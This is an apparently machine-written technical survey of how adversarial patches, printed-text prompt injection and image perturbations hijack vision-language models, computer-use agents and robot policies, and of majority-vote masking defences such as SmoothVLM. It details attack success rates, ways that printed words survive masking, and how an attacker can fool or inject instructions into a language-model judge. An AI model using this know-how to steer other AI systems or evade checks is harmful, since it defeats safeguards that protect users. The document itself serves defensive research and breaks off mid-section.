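# Defending vision-language models against adversarial image patches by combining answers from several partial or masked views

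## How an image patch can steer a vision-language model, and what a defender must specify

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Chat assistants use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, software agents use them to operate a computer from screenshots, and many robots run on models built from them. In each of these settings, a stranger may control part of the image, such as a poster on a wall, an advertisement on a web page, or a sticker on a box.

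An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image in which the attacker can set the pixels to any values. In visual prompt injection, image content makes a vision-language model (VLM) produce the attacker's output or carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. One family of defences leaves the model unchanged, runs it on several masked or cropped copies of the image, and combines the answers into one output using an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote. Each copy is called a view, and each run of the model is called a query.

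Attacks of this kind are older than VLMs. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* traces them to 2014, when researchers found that pixel changes too faint for a person to notice could control an image classifier's output. Outside a laboratory, attackers seldom control every pixel and do not always care whether anyone notices the change, so research moved towards patches that a person can print and stick onto an object.

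### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers called embeddings. A VLM adds a visual encoder, a network that divides the image into a grid of tiles and computes an embedding for each tile. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the encoded image as a sequence $\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_N$ and the encoded instruction as $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_M$. All of these vectors have the same length, and the model processes them as one concatenated sequence. (Papers often call the tiles "image patches". They have nothing to do with adversarial patches.)

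PaliGemma 2, an open VLM that Google released in December 2024, follows this design. The SigLIP encoder turns the picture into tokens in the format of the language model Gemma 2, which receives them before the user's words. No hard boundary in that sequence separates evidence from instructions. Training teaches the model to describe pictures and follow text, but this is a learned tendency, and the probability of every output word still depends on every token, regardless of who supplied it.

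NVIDIA gave PaliGemma 2 a photograph of a red traffic light and asked, "should I stop or go?" The model answered "stop", but NVIDIA made it answer "go" by altering only the image. The same procedure, aimed at a different word, produced "eject", which no designer of a traffic-light system would have listed as a possible answer. A VLM's wrong answer can be any text it is able to generate, whereas an ordinary image classifier can only choose a wrong label from a fixed set.

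### Patches, readable text and faint perturbations

The traffic light also gives a simple example of an optimised patch. NVIDIA confined the change to a white square that stood in for a sticker and computed the pixels inside it. Xu and colleagues define the operation exactly:

$$v' = (1-p)\odot v + p\odot\delta$$

Here $v$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is the content of the patch, $p$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch region and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can change the pixels inside the region in any way but can't change the rest of the image, so a view that hides the whole region contains no trace of the attack. NVIDIA warns that a slight shift, a shadow or camera noise can defeat simple patches. Attackers who prepare for such variation do better, as the robot experiments below show.

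A typographic attack needs no pixel optimisation, because the attacker writes words that the model can read. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, January 2026), the attacker prints an instruction on an everyday object, such as a sign or a bag, and leaves it in the camera's view. The attacker needs neither the model's parameters nor the user's question. Across ten VLMs, the attack success rate (ASR, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal) was 70% to 98% in simulation. On a ground vehicle with a camera, it stayed above 80% despite motion blur and changes in distance, text rotation and lighting.

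Unlike a patch, which can change one region without limit, a full-image perturbation changes every pixel slightly. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) let each colour value move by at most 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The altered picture still looks like the original to a person, but the VLM describes a different target picture chosen by the attacker. In August 2026 they tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (all 2026), without access to the models' internals. They counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o (2024) gave the model's captions of the altered and target pictures a similarity score of at least 0.5. The mean attack success rate (ASR) was 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on one GPT-5.6 version to 81.2% on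 Gemini.

A defender needs to distinguish these categories because masks and crops work better against some than others. Hiding one region of a full-image perturbation leaves the rest in place. Readable text inside a bounded region counts as a patch, because the definition lets the attacker choose any pixels, including ones that form letters. A proof that covers every patch of a given size therefore also covers a printed sign that fits within that size. A defence that relies on optimised patterns being fragile gives no such guarantee against text, because a model may still be able to read text that is badly damaged.

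Attackers can also combine typographic attacks with small pixel changes. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) studied typographic attacks at different font sizes and under different visual conditions. Cisco's blog series of the same name, which covers this work, reports that tiny type, heavy blur and rotation make the attacks less successful. *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* (Underhill, 2026) reports that small pixel changes raised the attack success rate on heavily blurred text from 0% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), and on rotated text from 0% to 16% for GPT-4o.

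A paper with "patch" in its title may still restrict how much the attacker can change each pixel. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) alters up to four tiles of a 7 × 7 grid but, in most experiments, caps the change at 16/255 per pixel, so its attacker is weaker inside the region than the definition allows. Its main results are similarity scores between the model's answer and the target text, for example 0.759 for GPT-4V (2023) and 0.772 for Claude 3.5 (2024). These are not success rates, and clean images already scored between about 0.37 and 0.52 on the four open models in the same study.

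### Two goals for the attacker

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced SmoothVLM, the defence described in the next section, in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*. They tested it on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, both from 2023, using two existing attacks that originally made faint changes across the whole image. For these tests, they confined each attack to a patch.

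In one attack, the attacker picks a target image, say of a weapon, and searches for patch content that brings the encoder's embeddings of the attacked image close to those of the target. If they are close enough, the language model can't tell the two images apart, because it never receives the pixels. The attacker needs access only to the encoder, which is often easy to get because, as Jia and colleagues note, many VLMs build on publicly available encoders such as CLIP.

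In the other attack, the attacker chooses a text and looks for patch content that raises the probability the whole model assigns to that text. This optimizes for the desired words directly but requires access to the language model as well as the encoder. Sun and colleagues call the embedding attack JIP and the target-text attack VAE, after the papers that introduced them, *Jailbreak in Pieces* and *Visual Adversarial Examples*.

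A VLM can express one idea in many ways, so Sun and colleagues need a judge, a model or program that decides whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. Their judge is a language model, and they count an attack as successful when it finds the VLM's answer synonymous with the attacker's target.

### Patch attacks in 2025 and 2026

LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 are now old models, but patch attacks are still a threat. In *InfraPatch*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) placed one grey square, covering about 5% of the image, in synthetic infrared pictures to try to make models report a giraffe. The attack success rate (ASR) was 86% to 100% on ten infrared-adapted variants of CLIP (2021), BLIP-2 (2023), OpenFlamingo (2023), LLaVA (2023–24) and related models. An image counted only if the model had not already reported a giraffe without the patch. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the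 model completely, computed a new patch for each image and never had to print it. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacks infrared VLMs in the physical world with a universal patch, meaning one pattern for many images.

An attacker can display a patch on a computer screen instead of printing it. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes such an attack on agents that operate a computer from screenshots. When a screenshot contains the altered screen region, the agent abandons the user's task and issues harmful commands. The same region works across different user requests and screen layouts.

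The most extensive recent evidence comes from robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output movements, and roboticists call any model that maps camera images to movements a policy. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used full access to one policy, FastWAM, to compute a 25-centimetre square patch, then placed it unchanged in simulated scenes for four other policies. The table gives the share of tasks completed by each policy, from 400 runs per policy and condition. The last column shows results for the same patch at the most damaging of three tabletop positions unrelated to the task's objects.

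| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch under a task object | Optimised patch elsewhere on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (2026) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 76.0% |
| LaWAM (2026) | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 80.3% |
| Cosmos Policy (2026) | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 76.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 75.3% |
| π0 (2024) | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 50.0% |

The random pattern is an important control because any unfamiliar square on the table disrupts these robots somewhat. The optimised patch disrupts all five far more, including the four whose internals the attacker never used. Moving the patch away from the object restored 26 to 41 percentage points of task success. Liu and colleagues also printed their patches, which disrupted a real robot.

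Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made patches that look like ordinary pictures instead of coloured noise. They report attack success rates of 79.3% to 100% on OpenVLA (2024) and π0-FAST (2025), but they count every failed task as a success for the attacker. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so the fair baseline for the lowest figure, 79.3%, is 39.5%. Their test on a real Franka robot arm is easier to interpret. While putting a slice of bread into a basket, the arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when the experimenters removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

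Other attacks require less access or information. Xu and colleagues attack VLAs using access to only the encoder. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compute a patch from a short opening part of a robot's run and find that it disrupts the rest, in simulation and on real robots. Attackers can also use readable signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used them to hijack VLM agents for drone landing, driving and aerial tracking, and one on a real robotic vehicle.

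In these studies, the strongest results for unrestricted patches are on open models and robot policies, while the attacks that succeeded against the commercial VLMs of August 2026 perturbed the full image. Commercial models may still be vulnerable to patches, since Jia and colleagues' results show that attacks computed on public encoders carry over to closed models. But these studies don't establish the attack success rate of patches against GPT-5.6.

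### Why several views can help

A patch occupies one part of an image, but the evidence for what the scene shows is usually spread across it. Suppose a defender cuts an image into four quarters and a small patch lies within one of them. The other three views are then free of the attack. If the question is "Is this a street or a kitchen?", all three probably still support the right answer, and a vote gives it. A localised attack has to affect most of the views to win the vote, and the defence works when most of the views also show enough of the scene to answer the question.

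In the same example, the vote goes wrong even without an attacker if the question concerns a price tag in one corner, because three of the four quarters do not contain the tag. Every method in this family has to hide enough of the image to neutralize the patch without hiding what the user asked about.

Researchers make the views in three main ways. SmoothVLM blanks out random pixels across the whole image in each view and takes a majority vote, which damages the patch in every view rather than removing it from some. Partial-perception supervision (DPS) queries the model on crops and uses those answers to correct the answer on the full image. Covering-mask methods use a fixed set of masks, called a covering mask set. Wherever a patch up to a stated size lies, at least one mask in the set hides it completely.

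### What to write down before choosing a defence

The covering property makes a certified guarantee possible, which is a proof that no attack within a stated class can change the result, whatever its pixels. Empirical robustness is resistance measured against particular attacks, and it gives no certainty about others. A certificate applies only to its stated class, so one that covers a single square patch of up to 5% of the image guarantees nothing about a patch of 6%, or about two small ones.

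A low attack success rate (ASR) is also of little use without high clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unattacked images with the defence switched on. A system that answers "I cannot tell" to every image is useless, even though its ASR is zero for most attack goals.

So the defender has to settle the threat model first. It has five parts.

1. Maximum patch size, in pixels, after the system has resized the image for the model. At a resolution of 224 × 224, 5% of the image is a square of about 50 × 50 pixels. A physical patch has no fixed pixel size: a 25-centimetre square fills more and more of the picture as a robot's wrist camera approaches it, and the defender has to plan for the closest approach.

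2. Number of patches. Most of the attacks above use one, but Sun and colleagues also tested two, and Ai and colleagues alter up to four regions. A robot with two cameras may see the same physical patch twice, in different places and at different sizes.

3. Allowed positions. "Anywhere" is the safe assumption. A narrower one is reasonable only if something enforces it, as when a browser agent knows which rectangle of the screenshot holds third-party advertising. Tests with patches at random positions can badly understate the danger, as the table of robot results shows.

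4. What the attacker knows. Ling and colleagues' attacker knows little more than the name of the system. Ai and colleagues' attacker sees the model's text answers, and Han and colleagues' black-box attacker sees a robot's predicted actions, with a default budget of about 205,000 queries per patch. Hu and colleagues' attacker has the complete model. Knowledge of the defence is a separate matter. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs knowing the masks, the crops and the aggregation rule, and a defence that has faced only attacks on the bare model has not had a serious test.

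5. The form of output to protect. A program can compare labels or yes/no answers exactly. Free text needs a judge, which can itself make mistakes. Robot actions are sequences of numbers, and two correct runs of the same task will rarely match. Hu and colleagues had to define success separately for labels, captions and yes/no answers, and a defender has to do the same for failure.

For a camera that checks whether a loading bay is clear, a defender might specify that the attacker knows the model and the defence, and can place one square patch of at most 50 × 50 pixels anywhere in a 224 × 224 image. The output to protect is the model's yes/no answer.

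## Masking random pixels and taking a majority vote: SmoothVLM

A defender usually doesn't know whether an image contains a patch, or where. SmoothVLM therefore makes several views of the whole image, each lightly damaged by blacking out random pixels. This relies on an effective patch being more sensitive to pixel changes than the rest of the scene. The defender chooses the number of views, $N$, and the share of pixels to black out in each view, $p$.

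### The algorithm

The procedure of Sun and colleagues has five steps.

1. Make $N$ copies of the input image.
2. In each copy, pick a share $p$ of the pixels at random and set all their colour channels to zero. Every copy gets its own random draw.
3. Query the VLM once on each copy, which gives the answers $R_1, \dots, R_N$.
4. Have the judge label each answer: 1 if it shows a successful attack, 0 if it does not.
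5. Find the majority label, then return one answer at random from those that carry it.

Writing $J(R_j)$ for the judge's label on answer $R_j$, the majority label is

$$A = \mathbb{I}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J(R_j) > \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The loading-bay camera's 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a masking rate of 10% blackens about 5,000 of them in each view. About 250 of these fall inside a 50 × 50 patch, and the other 2,250 patch pixels stay visible. In practice, every view still contains most of the patch, so the vote works only if the attack usually fails when a tenth of the patch's pixels are missing.

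The vote selects which answer to return and does not block any. If most answers are labeled 1, SmoothVLM returns one of the attacker's answers. If most are labeled 0, it returns any one of those. The label 0 covers everything except the attacker's text, including a correct description, a wrong description, and a remark that the picture is too grainy to make out.

Anyone who implements the method has to settle two discrepancies in the paper. The pseudocode counts a tie as a successful attack, while the formal definition above counts it as a failure. Ties can happen because every $N$ in the experiments is even. If the attack survives in each of two views independently with probability 5%, it succeeds 9.75% of the time under the pseudocode and 0.25% under the definition. An odd $N$ avoids the problem. The pseudocode also compares the text of an answer with the label $A$, when it should compare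 the answer's label.

### What SmoothVLM takes from earlier methods

SmoothVLM is modelled directly on SmoothLLM, a defence for text-only language models. SmoothLLM targets jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. In one common kind, the attacker appends a computed string of nonsense characters to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that these strings stop working when a small share of their characters changes. Their defence copies the prompt $N$ times, alters random characters in each copy, labels the answers as jailbroken or not, and returns a random answer from the majority. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 98% of prompts for Vicuna and about half for Llama 2, both models from 2023. With more than six copies and random character replacement, the success rate fell below 1% on both.

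Sun and colleagues keep this structure and exchange characters for pixels. They also change the judge, with consequences described further on.

Voting over randomly altered copies is an older idea. Randomised smoothing, a method for image classifiers, adds noise to many copies of an image and returns the most frequent label, with a proof that sufficiently small changes to the image can't alter the result. The variant nearest to SmoothVLM deletes pixels instead of adding noise. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep $k$ randomly chosen pixels out of $d$ and delete the rest. If an attacker has changed $\rho$ pixels, a view can differ from its clean counterpart only when at least one of the changed pixels is among those kept. The probability of this is

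$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}$$

and no label can gain or lose more than this share of the views, whatever the attacker put in those pixels.

The argument works only if most of the pixels are deleted. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept only 45 pixels per view and still classified about 97% of the digits correctly. For eight altered pixels, $\Delta$ is then about 0.38. If a digit wins more than 88% of the views of the clean image, it keeps its majority under any attack on eight pixels, apart from a small, adjustable risk of sampling error. On ImageNet photographs, the median guarantee covered 16 altered pixels, whereas a 50 × 50 patch has 2,500.

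SmoothVLM, by contrast, keeps 80% to 95% of the pixels, so nearly every view contains altered pixels. $\Delta$ is then practically 1 for any realistic patch, and the bound guarantees nothing. Sun and colleagues instead compute a probability of successful defence from an assumption about how fragile the patch is. The next section examines that assumption.

The two methods also differ in what the model receives. Levine and Feizi trained their classifier on images with missing pixels, which they encoded differently from every colour. SmoothVLM queries a VLM that has not been trained on such images, and it makes the masked pixels black, so the VLM cannot distinguish them from black specks in the scene.

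### Experiments on optimised patches

Before building the defence, Sun and colleagues tested whether patches stop working when some of their pixels are changed. They took 300 patched images on which the attack had succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-13B, so the undefended ASR was 100%. They then changed a share of the pixels, only inside the patch, by one of three methods. Masking set pixels to zero, swapping exchanged a pixel's colour channels, and replacing gave it a random new colour. (SmoothLLM uses "swap" to mean random replacement, so its swap results don't correspond to these.) Masking was the most consistent method, and with enough pixels masked, the ASR fell to about 5%.

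This experiment measures the patch's fragility but does not yet test a defence, because the experimenters knew where the patch was and left the rest of the image intact. A defender has to alter the whole image, even if that degrades the scene.

The main tests cover both attacks from the previous section, JIP on the encoder's embeddings and VAE on the output text. The defence altered 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the pixels and used 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 views. The ASR fell as the share of altered pixels or the number of views rose. It was clearly highest at 5%, especially with few views, but adding views lowered it considerably even then. Swapping colour channels again did worse than masking or replacing pixels. With ten views, the ASR on LLaVA-1.5 stayed under 5%. The defence was less effective on MiniGPT-4 at the same settings, but Sun and colleagues still report an overall range of 0% to 5.0% for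 the two models.

The sample is big enough to establish these large effects, but not an ASR of zero. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be about 1%. The paper also gives no pixel size for the tested patches, only the claim that the method handles patches "within reasonable sizes". A defender who has specified a maximum patch size has to repeat the test at that size to find out whether the method meets the specification.

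Sun and colleagues also tested two patches per image, again on 300 examples. The ASR fell as the number of views grew, for both attacks and all three kinds of alteration. This is plausible because random masking treats every part of the image alike and doesn't assume a particular number of patches. But they contradict themselves on the masking rate. They write that higher percentages lead to higher ASRs, then cite this as evidence that stronger alteration defends better. This is probably a slip, because the single-patch results show the opposite, but anyone who expects two patches should measure the effect of the masking rate rather than rely on the paper.

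All these attacks were computed against the model without masking. Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the masking, and a later section discusses that test along with those of other researchers.

### Recovery of the original answer

A failed attack does not guarantee a useful answer, so Sun and colleagues also tested whether SmoothVLM recovered the original one. They used a language model, Vicuna-30B, to judge whether SmoothVLM's answer on the patched picture agreed with the VLM's answer on the unpatched picture. They report recovery rates of 67.3% to 95.0%.

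In one example, SmoothVLM recovers the main object in a picture but not the details. The VLM describes the original picture as a black Mercedes SUV in a parking lot with two other cars. With the patch added, it describes a man and a woman lying in bed. SmoothVLM's answer has a Mercedes again, but with two people standing near it and no other vehicles. That answer would be good enough for a caption, but not for counting the cars in the lot.

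Recovery differs from clean accuracy in three ways. It is measured on patched images. The VLM's output is compared with its own earlier answer, which may be wrong. And the experiments use an empty text prompt, so the VLM gives a general description and never has to find a serial number or read a price tag. A recovery of 95% is therefore compatible with either a large loss or almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about small details. Sun and colleagues ran no test on clean images that would show which is true.

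The recovery results do help with choosing parameters. On MiniGPT-4, with few pixels masked and few views, the answer differed from the original far more often than the attack succeeded, so masking often blocked the attack without restoring the original answer. Recovery improved with more masking and more views, at least up to the tested limits of 20% of pixels and ten views. Masking at some higher rate must hide the scene itself, but the tests do not show where that happens.

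### Why printed words may survive the masking

An optimised patch has to satisfy a narrow numerical condition. For the embedding attack on LLaVA, Sun and colleagues say the attacked image has to come within a distance of 0.4 of the target across 576 tile embeddings. LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides the image into tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, or 196 pixels each. A masking rate of 10% turns about 20 pixels in each tile black, and the chance that a given tile has no masked pixels is about one in a billion. The masking therefore changes the input to every tile that the patch covers, and a finely balanced pattern can easily lose its effect.

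Recent measurements on a different kind of attack fit this account. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) studied full-image perturbations and moved the attacked picture sideways without changing any pixel value. In their example on LLaVA-1.5, a shift of three pixels restored the correct answer, but a shift of 14 pixels, exactly one tile, did not. Across three model families, most shifts weakened the attack, but shifts of one or two whole tiles, which keep each tile's contents lined up as the attacker arranged them, did not. The attack evidently depended on the arrangement of pixels within each tile.

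Printed words withstand random masking better, because a letter whose strokes are five pixels wide carries the same information many times over and is still easy to recognise with one pixel in ten removed. Chen and colleagues provide a suggestive comparison with a defence that blurs the picture slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it. They tested it on TextVQA, a set of questions that require reading text in a photograph. Under attack, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 48.6% to 10.9%, and the defence brought it back to 42.4%. On clean pictures, the defence lowered accuracy by less than three points, to 45.8%. It disrupted the perturbation but left the words in the picture legible, and presumably would have left an attacker's words legible too.

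This explanation does not come from measurements of SmoothVLM. Chen and colleagues used blurring and shifts, not random black pixels, and their attacks were faint changes to the whole image. Such fragility also doesn't guarantee that a defence will work, since Sun and colleagues say that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to full-image perturbations. They did not test printed words. Masking might well disrupt very small type, since Cisco's tests found that tiny or heavily blurred text is already a weak attack.

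If the words stay legible after masking, voting cannot help. Every view masks the same share of the image, so a sign that is legible in one view is probably legible in nearly all of them, and adding views only makes the attacker's majority more certain. A defender can test for this before building the voting step by pasting instructions in several type sizes onto ordinary pictures, masking 5% to 20% of the pixels, and recording how often the VLM follows the instructions in a single view.

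### A judge that knows the attacker's target

A more basic problem with SmoothVLM as published is that its judge can label an answer only by comparing it with the attacker's target text. An evaluator has that text because they made the attack, but a defender who receives a picture from a stranger does not.

With such a judge, the defender would hardly need the vote. They could return any answer labelled 0, and at least one would exist unless the attack had survived in all $N$ views. Voting is useful when nobody knows the target, but the reported ASRs do not cover that case. They show that the attacker's text rarely appears in a majority of the masked views. A working system would need a different judge, and how often it returned a good answer would depend on that judge.

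SmoothLLM does not have this difficulty, because whether an answer is harmful can be judged from the answer itself, without knowing the attacker's target. Robey and colleagues judged answers using a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", a trained safety classifier called Llama Guard, or GPT-4, depending on the attack.

**Fixed answers.** The simplest option is to do without a judge. The loading-bay camera needs only "yes" or "no", so the defender can restrict the output to those two words and have a program count them. The vote is then on the answers themselves, so the defender doesn't need to know which one the attacker wants.

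**Clustering by meaning.** In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for free text that also needs no target. It keeps a list of distinct answers with a count for each. A language model checks whether each new answer means the same as one already on the list. If so, that answer's count goes up by one. Otherwise, the new answer joins the list with a count of one. At the end, the system returns the answer with the highest count. They designed the procedure for noise added to the whole image, but the counting works equally well with masked views.

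Clustering the answers can let an attacker win with fewer views. The published rule has only two labels, so the attacker needs at least half the views, but when there are many clusters, the largest can be much smaller than that. Suppose the attack survives in three of ten views and produces "eject" each time, while the other seven views give accurate but different descriptions of a street, one mentioning the cars, another the weather. A strict judge puts these seven descriptions into separate clusters, and "eject" wins with three votes. A lenient judge merges them, but may also merge answers that differ in substance, such as "the bay is clear" and "the bay is clear apart from a pallet". Asking narrow questions with short answers reduces the problem. The system can also return an answer only if its cluster holds more than half the views, and otherwise report that there is no agreement.

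**A harm classifier** keeps the two labels of the original algorithm, but 1 now means that the answer is harmful, regardless of who wanted it. Seferis and colleagues tested the idea on LLaVA 1.6 (2024) with requests such as instructions for robbing a bank, using the language model Gemma 2 (2024) to judge the answers. They point out that the vote then produces only a verdict of "harmful" or "harmless", so the defender still needs a rule for what to return. For one of the four requests they plot, most answers were harmful even with the noise, and a majority vote cannot correct a model that fails in most views.

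The larger problem is that a harm classifier misses attacks whose output reads as harmless. It passes both "Go" at a red light and "the bay is clear". It also passes the output of attacks that replace the user's task with another innocuous one, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do with full-image perturbations in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*. A harm classifier suits a public chat service where jailbreaks are the main threat, but it does little to protect a robot or an inspection camera.

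Harm judges also misclassify confused answers. Robey and colleagues noticed that with four copies or fewer, altering 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher ASR than altering fewer. The model had replied that the prompt made no sense, and the phrase-list judge counted this as a jailbreak because the reply contained no apology. Heavily masked images will probably produce similar replies, so the defender should decide in advance how the judge should classify answers like "I can't make out the image".

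In a refinement meant to preserve ordinary performance, Robey and colleagues declare a jailbreak only if all $N$ answers are jailbroken, and otherwise return the model's answer to the unaltered prompt. This rule would undo the defence if applied as written to image patches. Masking breaks the patch in most views, so the system detects no attack and queries the VLM on the original image, where the patch is intact. Their reported ASRs of 0% to 2% against nonsense suffixes suggest that their code does not follow the written rule, and a defender should not copy the rule from the text.

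Any judge makes mistakes, and Seferis and colleagues work out what these do to a vote between two classes. If a share $s$ of the answers truly belongs to one class and the judge mislabels each answer with probability $\epsilon$, in either direction, the expected share of votes for that class is

$$s(1-\epsilon) + (1-s)\epsilon$$

With 95% good answers and a judge that errs one time in ten, 86% of the votes go to the good class. The majority is smaller but still correct as long as the judge's error rate $\epsilon$ is below one half. The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, and an attacker has good reason to break that assumption. The attacker can choose a target text that the judge mistakes for a normal answer, or one that contains an instruction to the judge, which is usually a language model that reads the VLM's output. Testing a judge only on ordinary answers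 will therefore understate its error rate under attack.

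## Working out what SmoothVLM's probability bound promises

Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM a "certifiable defense mechanism" because they derive a lower bound on the probability that the vote defeats a patch. The algebra is short and mostly right. The bound's usefulness depends on its inputs, which describe how a particular model responds to a particular patch when some of the patch's pixels are blacked out.

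### Two assumptions about masking

Sun and colleagues call an $m \times n$-pixel patch $q$-unstable with error $\epsilon$ if the attack fails with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ whenever masking changes at least a share $q$ of the patch's pixels. That share is $qmn$ pixels, rounded up to $\lceil qmn \rceil$.

This definition covers only masking inside the patch. SmoothVLM masks pixels across the whole image, which may give the patch more influence over the answer. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that masking the rest of the image lowers the probability of defeating the attack by at most $\mu$, so the probability is at least $1-\epsilon-\mu$ when enough patch pixels change.

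SmoothLLM, the text defence behind SmoothVLM, rests on a stricter assumption. Robey and colleagues suppose that an attack always fails once $k$ or more of its characters change, and they openly call this a simplification. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it with 500 harmful requests on small versions of Vicuna and Llama 2. The attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 is

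$$\text{ASR}(k) = 0.165\,e^{-0.112k} + 0.043$$

so about 4% of the attacks would succeed however many characters the defender changed. An error term like $\epsilon$ is therefore necessary. Kumarappan and Mehrotra add one too, and they specify what the probability refers to, namely the random draw of the alterations, given that at least $k$ characters changed. Sun and colleagues leave this open, but their derivation needs the same reading.

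### From one view to the vote

Write $\text{Bin}(n, x)$ for the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $x$. If every pixel goes black with probability $p$, the number of masked pixels inside the patch is $\text{Bin}(mn, p)$. When this number reaches the threshold, the attack fails with probability at least $1-\epsilon-\mu$. When it doesn't, the derivation gives the defender no credit and counts the view as lost. The probability $\alpha$ that the attack fails in one view therefore satisfies

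$$\alpha \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon-\mu)\; P\big[\text{Bin}(mn, p) \ge \lceil qmn \rceil\big]$$

SmoothVLM draws its $N$ masks independently, so for a fixed image the number of views in which the attack fails is $\text{Bin}(N, \alpha)$, and

$$P[\text{defence succeeds}] = P\big[\text{Bin}(N, \alpha) \ge \lceil N/2 \rceil\big]$$

This probability never falls when $\alpha$ rises, so putting the lower bound for $\alpha$ into the second formula gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole defence succeeds. "Succeeds" means only that the returned answer does not match the attacker's text.

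The second formula counts a tie as a successful defense. This matches the paper's formal definition but not its pseudocode, which requires $N/2 + 1$ good views when $N$ is even. One line of the proof also reverses the majority inequality, but the next line corrects it.

### A worked example

A 32 × 32 patch has 1,024 pixels, so if $q = 0.10$, at least 103 of them have to change. Suppose also that $\epsilon + \mu = 0.10$ and that the defender uses ten views. The table gives the bound for several masking rates under both tie rules.

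| Masking rate $p$ | Chance that a view masks at least 103 patch pixels | Lower bound for $\alpha$ | Bound for the vote, ties to defender | Bound for the vote, ties to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 11% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 12% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.9996 | 0.996 |
| 15% | above 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |

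At a masking rate of 10%, the average view masks 102.4 patch pixels, so roughly half the views miss the threshold. Adding views then makes the bound worse. With ties going to the defender, it falls from 0.47 with ten views to 0.38 with 20 and 0.14 with 100, because a larger vote is more likely to match the more common outcome, which here is a lost view. Voting helps only when $\alpha$ exceeds one half, which for this patch happens at a masking rate of about 10.2%. The defender should therefore set $p$ above $q$ by enough to cover the random variation in the number of masked patch pixels, which here has a standard deviation of about ten pixels.

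The defence can still work when the bound is near zero. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, extra views lowered the ASR considerably even at 5% masking, where the bound in this example guarantees nothing. The defence does better than the bound because the derivation counts some views as failures even when the attack doesn't work on them, and many attacks fail well before a tenth of their pixels are masked.

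The table also holds $\epsilon + \mu$ fixed at 0.10 while the masking rate triples, which is optimistic because heavier masking hides more of the scene, so $\mu$ should grow with $p$. Sun and colleagues' test with masks inside the patch suggests an $\epsilon$ of around 0.05, but they report no measured value for $\mu$. A defender can instead estimate $\alpha$ directly, without $q$, $\epsilon$ or $\mu$, by masking whole attacked images at the intended rate and counting how often the attack fails in a single view.

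If $\epsilon$ is held fixed, the formula implies that larger patches are easier to defeat. At 11% masking, enlarging the patch from 32 × 32 to 50 × 50 pixels raises the chance of reaching the threshold from 0.84 to 0.95, because the masked share of a larger patch varies less around its average. But a larger patch also gives the attacker more pixels to work with, which should increase $\epsilon$, so an $\epsilon$ measured at one patch size can't be relied on for another.

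The derivation also has a gap that matters for printed words. The definition of instability counts pixels that change, while the binomial formula counts pixels that the defence masks. A pixel that was already black stays the same when SmoothVLM sets it to zero. If half of the 1,024 pixels are pure black, as in a sign with heavy lettering, a masking rate of 15% changes only 77 pixels on average, and about one view in a thousand reaches 103. The bound then falls from 0.9999 to almost zero. Robey and colleagues' formula for text accounts for the equivalent case, in which a random character is the same as the one it replaces.

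### An average over patches is not a value for each patch

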